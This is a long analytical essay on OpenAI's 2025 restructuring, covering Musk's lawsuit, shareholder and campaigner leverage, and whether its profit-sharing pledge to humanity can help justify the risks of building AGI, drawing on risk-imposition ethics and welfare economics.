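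Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the decision would set a precedent for looting charities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that, a week after the verdict, Musk's lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase about his separate antitrust claims. The appeal is unlikely to succeed, because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact and the judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this one (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). If Musk did win, he would probably get another chance to argue that OpenAI had broken its promise, not a ruling that it had.

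Musk wanted OpenAI to undo its for-profit structure and remove Altman, and he asked for the damages to go to its charity, which might then have had far more to give away. But his legal theory was about what OpenAI owed to a donor. Even a complete victory would have left open what OpenAI owes to people who have donated nothing, who include nearly everyone the charter mentions.

### Shareholders

OpenAI Group's shareholders can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the company's mission. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law limits these suits to shareholders who own at least 2% of the company, alone or together. At a valuation of $852 billion, 2% is about $17 billion of stock. Microsoft and the Foundation each hold that much, but an ordinary employee would need many colleagues to join the suit.

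The ownership threshold for suing will fall sharply if OpenAI goes public. Shareholders of a company listed on a national exchange can sue if they own 2% of its stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A small charity or a union pension fund could afford that.

Winning would be much harder. Delaware law treats a director as having balanced the interests properly if she was informed, had no personal stake in the decision and made a decision that a sensible person could approve. Suppose the directors spend $30 billion on data centers and nothing on free services for poor countries. They could say that better models will help everyone eventually, and a judge would almost certainly leave the decision alone. Under the same law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit.

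*Not for Private Gain* made a more basic objection to relying on shareholders: they have strong financial reasons to favor profit over the mission. They can sue over neglect of profit as well as neglect of the mission. The objection is convincing for most shareholders, but if OpenAI went public, one unusual shareholder with $2 million in shares could bring a case.

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, is skeptical that corporate structures do much by themselves. Her report for the AI Now Institute, *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google is a conventional company, while OpenAI and Anthropic adopted special structures to protect their missions. She found that all three still ended up settling conflicts in favor of financial interest. She expects public listings to further weaken the incentive to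 put the mission first.

Lévesque (2026) also thinks that a listing gives outsiders some new tools. *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the report, mentions shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies. Activist shareholders can propose resolutions and embarrass directors at annual meetings, but they would have less leverage at OpenAI than at most companies because the Foundation appoints the board. Securities law requires listed companies to disclose their main risks and lets investors sue if false statements cost them money.

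The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has already written to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock markets, asking it to make OpenAI disclose how its charity's control could hurt investors. Bracy and Aguilar want the commission to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI does so. They complain that the commission has proposed rules that would require less disclosure from the most valuable newly listed companies.

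Campaigners for the public therefore argued that investors needed protection from a charity. The tactic is sensible because the commission can demand information, although it has no power to enforce a promise to humanity. A full prospectus might reveal the terms of the Foundation's warrant and how the company interprets "safety and security", which would help everyone judge the promise. But if OpenAI misled investors about these matters, any damages would go to the investors.

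### What campaigners achieved

Members of the public could not sue, so they wrote letters. *Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general to demand answers from OpenAI and to make sure the nonprofit stayed in control. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organizations, including charities and labor groups, pressed California to protect the nonprofit's assets. Twelve former OpenAI employees, who were not parties to Musk's case, asked the judge to consider their views.

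Within weeks of the April 2025 letter, OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control. The timing suggests that the letter helped, but the attorneys general were already examining the company. Delaware had opened its review six months earlier. Bonta said his investigation had lasted a year and a half by October 2025, which implies that it began in the spring of 2024, about a year before the letter. The campaigners therefore probably didn't cause the investigations, despite the headline on Bracy and Aguilar's article. They more likely gave the two offices legal arguments, public support and a clear idea of what to ask for.

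They mostly asked for control. In the letter, they criticized the end of the profit cap, which they said might be a "massive reallocation of wealth" from humanity to shareholders. But they also argued that no amount of money would serve the nonprofit's purpose as well as control of a leading AI company. That was a defensible priority for people worried about catastrophe.

### Why control survived and the cap did not

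One explanation for this outcome is that charity law protected the nonprofit's control and its right to payment for its assets, so these partly survived, while everything that rested on OpenAI's word did not. *Not for Private Gain* listed six safeguards that the December 2024 plan put in danger, and what became of them gives a fair test:

| Safeguard before the recapitalization | What it rested on | What happened to it |
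|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | The nonprofit's certificate and the subsidiary's operating agreement | Inside the company, guaranteed only for safety and security issues |
| Directors owe the public a duty that states can enforce | Charity law | Kept for the Foundation's directors |
| Investors' returns have a cap and the nonprofit owns the excess | Contracts with investors | Replaced with stock and a warrant |
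| Most directors are independent | OpenAI's own commitment | Kept for the company's board, in the agreement with California |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | OpenAI's structure and its contract with Microsoft | Replaced with control of the company, while Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology until 2032 |
| OpenAI will stop competing and assist a safer project | The charter | Still published, but not binding on the company |

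The explanation works well for the directors' duty, which came directly from charity law and survived, and for the stop-and-assist commitment, which was only a policy and remains one. It fails for the safeguard of independent directors, which rested on OpenAI's own commitment but is now easier to enforce because California asked for it in writing.

The profit cap is a bigger problem for the explanation, because the nonprofit's claim to profits above it did not depend on OpenAI's goodwill. *Not for Private Gain* cites Altman's May 2023 testimony to Congress that "binding legal commitments" capped investors' profits and that the nonprofit kept all the remaining value for humanity. The nonprofit's right to that value was a charitable asset, so the attorneys general had as much authority over it as over the charity's buildings or bank accounts.

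Charity law protects the value of a charity's assets rather than their form. A charity that owns a farm can sell it for a fair price and spend the money on its work. Similarly, the nonprofit could exchange its claim to profits above the cap for stock, as long as the stock was worth enough. It is doubtful that it was, but the attorneys general had a legal reason to ask about the price and no obvious reason to insist on the cap itself. The nonprofit's control of OpenAI was much harder to replace with money.

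A fair price in 2025 could make up for the charity's expected loss, but the public could still lose the cap's guarantee that most of an extreme fortune would go to a charity.

Bargaining power explains the rest. The terms that survived were those that someone able to obstruct the deal had insisted on. Jennings and Bonta used the threat of going to court to secure nonprofit control and safety. Microsoft and the recent investors, who also had power over the deal, wanted ordinary stock. Nobody in a comparable position seems to have fought for the cap. Bargaining power also explains why independent directors did well despite having little legal protection at the start. It is impossible to know whether the states could have saved part of the excess if they had made it a priority.

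Investors could protect themselves in these negotiations because they had signed contracts covering what would happen if OpenAI changed its structure. The public had no contract and depended on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who answer to their states' voters. Those states have about 40 million residents, about 0.5% of the people OpenAI promised to benefit.

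## How much such a pledge can count towards justifying risk

According to the argument from shared benefits, a company that exposes everyone to some risk of catastrophe treats them more fairly if it also promises them a share of the gains. In October 2025, the share OpenAI had assigned to its nonprofit shrank from all returns above the profit caps to 26% of the stock and a warrant. How much this weakens the argument depends on the promise's role in justifying the risk.

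A pledge might help justify risk by compensating people for the danger, as an airport might pay its neighbors for the noise. It might give them a reason to accept the danger, as a patient accepts a risky operation because it may cure her. Or it might be evidence of the developer's good faith, which matters because the public can't inspect most of a developer's safety work and has to judge that work partly by how the developer behaves in other areas. A pledge can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, since a sincere company might promise far too little to compensate anyone and a cynical one might end up paying a lot.

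### Compensating people for the danger

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that compensation can take the place of consent. He was responding to a problem with strong individual rights. If everyone has a right not to be put at risk, a driver would need permission from every person she might hit, and hardly anyone could do anything. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, and *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*, a 2012 survey by Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, covers the debate about it. As Hayenhjelm reconstructs Nozick's solution in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, a person may do something risky without asking if she commits in advance to fully compensating anyone she harms. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened.

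OpenAI's pledge assigned profits above a cap to a charity if the company succeeded, but it offered nothing in particular to people the technology harmed. If a criminal used an AI system to empty a translator's bank account, no rule entitled the translator to any of those profits.

A commitment to compensate people, of the kind Nozick discusses, could not cover extinction, which is the risk that matters most here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that, on his account, an act needs the victim's consent when compensation is impossible or very difficult, as with killing. A developer could not compensate eight billion dead people. Nozick set this limit even though he was unusually willing, for a philosopher, to let people pay compensation instead of asking for consent.

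Hayenhjelm doubts that an advance promise of compensation can justify even a smaller risk. She thinks compensation can right a wrong when it expresses sincere regret and an intention not to do the same thing again. A company can't express either before it acts, so it can offer only money. She cites Peter Railton's complaint against Nozick that compensation then becomes "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". Enough money may persuade people to accept a risk, but someone still has to ask for their consent.

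She does leave compensation a smaller role in spreading the burdens and benefits of a risk more fairly. Her example is a community that has agreed nuclear power is worth the danger and then pays the people who live next to the plant. This comes close to supporting the argument from shared benefits, but the community in her example had already agreed to the plant.

The timing of the payment also matters. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, imagines ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of being severely injured by falling airplane parts. Society could pay $500,000 to each person who is injured, or 50 cents in advance to each person at risk. Either way, the average payment is 50 cents per person at risk. But Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, a farmer who has lost an arm, that his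 50 cents settled the matter.

For most harms, then, it is better to pay the victims afterward. After an extinction there would be no victims left to pay, so only money they had already received could have compensated them. The excess would have come far too late. The closest thing to an advance payment is what the Foundation gives away now.

Endörfer also discusses the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle that a risk is permissible only if its victims are guaranteed compensation, and thinks something like this principle is necessary. OpenAI reserved the right to update the arrangement when it announced the cap, so it never offered a guarantee. The pledge was therefore weak as compensation from the start, and removing the cap mostly reduced a sum that people could not have relied on.

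### Giving people a reason to accept the danger

A defender of OpenAI could answer that no important technology would pass a test of actual consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about cars, noting that if driving needed everyone's agreement, any resident could stop anyone else from driving in her town. It also describes an alternative from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Each person has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, two drivers endanger each other, and in exchange both get to drive.

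A farmer in Kenya doesn't expose OpenAI's executives to any comparable danger, so she has to receive some other benefit in exchange for the risk they impose on her. Without a pledge, OpenAI could tell her only that she would probably gain from better medicines and cheaper goods. With the pledge, it could add that if it made an extreme fortune, a charity working for her would own most of it. This was a real improvement. But Hansson's condition requires that the farmer herself benefit, not just humanity on balance. It also requires a system, which suggests rules that she can count on and that OpenAI cannot rewrite alone.

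Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts the people involved in a risk into those exposed to it, those who benefit and those who decide. OpenAI's executives belong to all three groups. An AI catastrophe would kill them too, which gives them a reason to be careful that the absentee owner of a chemical plant doesn't have. Most other people are only exposed. A pledge can make them beneficiaries as well, but it doesn't let them decide. Under OpenAI's structure, the nonprofit's board was to decide for them.

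Endörfer works within contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Under this theory, small gains to millions of people can't be added up to outweigh one person's death. Endörfer concentrates on cases in which one group gets all the benefits and another gets only the risk, because the need to justify the risk to the second group is clearest there. If OpenAI shared its gains widely, fewer people would bear the risk without benefiting, and this is probably the most a pledge can contribute.

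Someone could still object that the danger was greater than necessary. Cai thinks people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at a lower one. Suppose building AGI five years later would bring the same cures with half the chance of catastrophe. A share of the profits would not answer a person who preferred to wait. OpenAI could reply that people will die in those five years of diseases that AGI might have cured. A man with a terminal illness could reasonably accept a much larger risk than a healthy teenager, so no single offer will suit them both.

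Some legal scholars would also give a dollar of promised gains less weight than a dollar of expected harm. Geistfeld argues in *Reconciling Cost-Benefit Analysis with the Principle That Safety Matters More Than Money* that when people have not consented to a risk, their safety deserves more weight than the ordinary economic interests of those who endanger them. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, gives avoiding harm priority over providing benefits. Cures complicate this distinction, since preventing a death from cancer also avoids a harm. But the prospect of cures is a reason to build AGI whoever owns the profits, so it does not make the profit pledge more valuable.

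### Compensation that could be paid and compensation that is

In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that help some people and hurt others. Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that a change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. The winners don't have to pay anything. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. He said that whether the landowners should in fact be compensated was "a political question." If the winners do pay and nobody ends up worse off, economists call the change a Pareto improvement, and everyone has a reason to support it or at least no reason to oppose it.

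Suppose AGI makes some people $10 trillion richer and costs others $2 trillion in lost wages. The winners could repay the losers and keep $8 trillion, so AGI passes the test even if the losers are never repaid.

OpenAI argued in 2023 that the upside of AGI was too great for society to stop developing it. That argument depended on how large the gains were, not on who got them. The profit cap was a step toward actual compensation, because it gave the nonprofit a contractual right to profits above the cap before anyone knew whether there would be any. When OpenAI exchanged that right for 26% of the stock, most of that excess became money that investors could choose whether to share. They could still give the world everything OpenAI pays out above $272 billion and have excellent returns, but no contract now requires it. A broken pledge leaves the public where it was before the promise, with compensation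 that is merely possible. OpenAI kept part of its pledge, so the public moved most of the way back to that position.

In his 2026 principles, Altman left it largely to governments to share the money, which is close to Kaldor's position that whether to compensate people is a political question. But until a government shares the money, OpenAI can't count it as something that people exposed to the risk will receive.

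Hicks (1939) acknowledged in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* that reformers had usually left losers without compensation, so that progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" and given good policy a bad name. He still did not think that winners should always compensate losers. DeMartino is more critical. In *Harming Irreparably*, he argues that leading economists promoted financial liberalization although they knew it would hurt many people, and that the harm often fell on the most vulnerable.

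The test can also approve a change and then approve reversing it, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Adding up people's gains in money has a similar problem, which Feldman says can arise when the change alters relative prices. AGI would probably alter them by making some kinds of work very cheap while land and energy stayed scarce. So even the question of whether the gains would be large enough to compensate everyone might not have one consistent answer.

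### What the pledge was worth to one person

The value of a profit pledge to someone exposed to the risk is roughly:

V = p × (G / N) × s × k × r

V is the average amount she can expect, p is the chance that the company succeeds, G is what it then pays its owners, s is the pledged share, and N is the number of people in the world. The chance that the company keeps the pledge if it succeeds is k, and the chance that the benefit reaches her is r.

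Suppose OpenAI pays out $10 trillion in a world of 8.2 billion people, which comes to about $1,220 each. With caps totaling $272 billion, the nonprofit's old claim covers 97% of this. The table gives the amounts before any discount for p, k or r, along with what the Foundation has already received or given:

| Source of the money | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Old claim, if OpenAI pays out $10 trillion | $9.73 trillion | About $1,190 |
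| 26% of the stock, if OpenAI pays out $10 trillion | $2.6 trillion | About $317 |
| Foundation's assets at the end of 2025 | $167 billion | About $20 |
| Grants approved over eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | About 12 cents |
| Grants awarded in 2025 | $41 million | Half a cent |

The discounts make a large difference. If OpenAI has a 10% chance of such success, a 50% chance of keeping the old pledge and a 50% chance of reaching a particular person, the $1,190 is worth about $30 to her. The new claim deserves a higher k because the Foundation already owns the stock. At 90%, with the other chances unchanged, the $317 is worth about $14. (This leaves out dilution, which lowers the figure, and the warrant, which raises it.)

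So a smaller claim can be worth more if it is safer. If k is 90% for the stock, the old claim was worth more only if it had at least a 24% chance of lasting until OpenAI was that rich. Someone who always expected OpenAI to drop the cap could welcome the exchange. But this is a poor defense for OpenAI, since OpenAI largely controlled whether the cap lasted.

These amounts are all small compared with the danger. Suppose a woman would want $1,000 to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death. At the same rate she would want $100,000 for a 1% chance, and in practice she would probably want much more, because money is no use if she dies. At the original rate, the full $1,190 would compensate her for about a one-in-8,400 chance of death, and the discounted $30 for about three in a million. Many AI researchers think the chance of an extremely bad outcome is at least 10%.

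The comparison looks different for the very poor, because $1,190 is more than many of them live on in a year. Some might gladly take it. Hayenhjelm warns that if a payment justifies a harm whenever the victim ends up better off overall, people who lack food or shelter become the cheapest to harm.

### What the sums leave out

Dividing money by the world's population undervalues things that people can share. If the Foundation spent $8.2 billion developing a vaccine, the cost would be $1 per person, but the vaccine might save that person's life. The same is true of open data about diseases. A charity with $2.6 trillion would therefore do better to fund things like these than to mail everyone $317.

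Cheaper goods could also be worth more than any payment. If AGI cut the cost of living by 10% for a family that spends $20,000 a year, the family would save $2,000 a year. But, as with free tutoring from ChatGPT, the family could get this benefit from a company that had promised nothing. Cures and low prices can count towards justifying AGI, but the pledge should get credit only for what it adds to them.

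The formula also leaves out losses. If wealth and power collect in a few companies, a person may lose her job or much of her political influence. The old structure would have dealt with this problem oddly, by giving most of an extreme fortune to one charity. A board of perhaps ten people controlling $9.7 trillion would itself have been an alarming concentration of power, even if they meant well.

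### The pledge pays only if the catastrophe doesn't happen

Unlike fire insurance, which pays out when a house burns down, a share of AI profits pays nothing if AGI kills the people it was promised to. It pays out if AGI goes well and the company gets rich, which is when most people need help least.

The same problem arises in disasters that leave survivors. Suppose a terrorist group uses an OpenAI model to make a virus that kills ten million people. Lawsuits, bans and frightened customers could wipe out most of the company's value. Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock, so the Foundation would then lose most of its money just when the victims' families needed it.

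In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. A profit share doesn't help a developer meet this condition, because the money arrives only if there is little to repair. The principle may be too strict, since it might also rule out dams and nuclear power. But in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) finds serious practical difficulties with two alternatives, a threshold below which risks violate nobody's rights and a duty to compensate for every infringement.

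The 2025 exchange reduced this fault somewhat, because the Foundation no longer has to wait for the excess. It can sell stock before a disaster and put the money into something safer. It can also spend money on making a disaster less likely, as its resilience program does. This spending helps people in situations where a profit share would not, although in 2026 it was a very small part of the Foundation's wealth.

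### The pledge gets harder to keep as it becomes more valuable

With caps of $272 billion, investors would have gained only $28 billion from ending the pledge if OpenAI paid out $300 billion in total. If it paid out $1 trillion, they would have gained up to $728 billion, and at $10 trillion, up to $9.7 trillion. Legal fees, bad publicity and anger among employees would also have increased, but probably by a smaller proportion. Investors therefore have the strongest reason to want the pledge ended when it would do the most good.

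So k in the formula falls as G rises. Suppose the old pledge had an 80% chance of surviving if OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, but only an 8% chance if it paid out $10 trillion. Before the other discounts, the pledge would be worth about $71 to each person in the first case and about $95 in the second. The excess is thirteen times as large in the second case, but the pledge is worth only a third more. Multiplying an enormous possible sum by a fixed chance that the pledge is kept will therefore overestimate what the pledge is worth.

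OpenAI's history fits this pattern, since it removed the cap in the year that investors first valued the company at more than the total of the capped claims. This is not conclusive, because OpenAI also needed much more money that year and might have dropped the cap even if the right to profits above it had still looked worthless.

Ordinary stock is less prone to this fault. When OpenAI's investors get richer, the Foundation gets richer in proportion, so they can profit from success without taking anything from the Foundation. They could still want its shares, because a stake worth $2.6 trillion would be tempting. The Foundation's board could agree to another exchange.

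### What the pledge shows about OpenAI's good faith

A promise is strong evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would be unlikely to make it. By that standard, the 2019 pledge was only modest evidence. OpenAI gave up little at the time, because the profit caps were high enough for investors to accept, and the pledge probably made the company more attractive to idealistic engineers.

To give a sense of scale with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that OpenAI is sincere about sharing the gains. She thinks a sincere company would make the pledge 90% of the time and a cynical one 60% of the time, so hearing the pledge should raise her estimate to 60%. She then learns that OpenAI has removed the cap. If a sincere company in its position would have done this 50% of the time and a cynical one 95% of the time, her estimate should fall to about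 44%. She ends up only a little more suspicious than she began, since honest people might have made the same decision under the same financial pressure.

The way OpenAI loosened the cap in 2023 is more worrying than the decision to remove it. The need for money may explain the 20% yearly increases in the cap, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI kept quiet about them while presenting the cap as a check on its recklessness. In OpenAI's defense, it had warned in 2019 that its structure might change, and in 2025 it left the nonprofit in control, although under pressure from two attorneys general.

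Lévesque found that leading AI companies put financial interest first whatever their structure. She points to the capital needed to train and run AI systems, which forces companies to keep raising money. If she is right, OpenAI's leaders deserve less blame, but the public should also trust such pledges less, because the need for money would probably lead even a sincere developer to revise them.

Good faith also can't justify a risk by itself. A surgeon who sincerely wants to help still shouldn't try an untested operation on someone who hasn't agreed to it. Good faith matters mainly as evidence of how careful a company will be. A company that changes a promise about money when it becomes expensive might also hesitate to delay a dangerous model when the delay would cost billions. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI's safety promises are now more legally binding than its promise to the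 public about profits ever was.

### What can be said for the pledge

The removal of OpenAI's cap is a single case, so it doesn't show that such pledges never last. A simple rule for learning from very few cases, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, starts with even odds and adjusts them after each result. Under this rule, one failure lowers the chance that the next pledge succeeds from one in two to one in three, a substantial drop. But OpenAI's pledge didn't fail completely, because the nonprofit kept control and received a large stake.

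OpenAI's costs rose, and competitors offered investors uncapped returns. People do not usually blame someone for changing a promise that has become impossible to keep, but this excuse is much weaker for the caps on returns from money OpenAI had already raised.

A very large charity that works for the public also owns a large part of OpenAI, and it would not otherwise exist. If OpenAI had started as an ordinary company, the public would have had no claim on its profits except through taxes. People lost a great deal relative to the 2019 pledge, but relative to a developer that promised nothing, they gained about $20 each on paper, and perhaps $317 each if OpenAI becomes extremely successful. Not all of this gain is due to the pledge, because charity law would have required some payment for the nonprofit's assets anyway.

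The promise also gave the public something to appeal to. Campaigners quoted OpenAI's statements when they asked the attorneys general to step in, and the nonprofit stayed in control. They would have had a much weaker case against a company that had never claimed to work for humanity. The law gave the two attorneys general their power, but the public commitments made it easier to explain how OpenAI should use the charity's assets and why its plan fell short.

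### How much weight is left

On the harshest reading, OpenAI showed that a developer will revise any promise about profits once keeping it becomes expensive. People exposed to the risk should then count only what a charity already owns or has given away, which is about $20 per person. The pledge would not meaningfully compensate anyone, would give people almost no reason to accept the danger, and would be slight evidence against OpenAI's good faith.

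On the most generous reading, OpenAI replaced an unworkable promise with a smaller but safer one. The Foundation's stock would be worth about 27% of the old claim in the $10 trillion case, before discounts, and considerably more than the old claim if OpenAI is only moderately successful. This is a partial answer to the complaint that the public bears the risk while investors take the reward. On this reading, there would also be roughly as much reason to trust OpenAI's good faith as there was before the pledge.

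The generous reading is more convincing for the stock the Foundation already holds, and the harsh reading is more convincing for anything OpenAI has said it will share later. On either reading, the pledge probably makes OpenAI's conduct somewhat less unfair than that of a developer whose owners keep everything, but it does little more than that to justify the risk. Even if OpenAI had kept the cap and eventually paid out $10 trillion, the $1,190 per person would have been far too little for most people to accept a 1% chance of death, and nobody would have asked for their consent.
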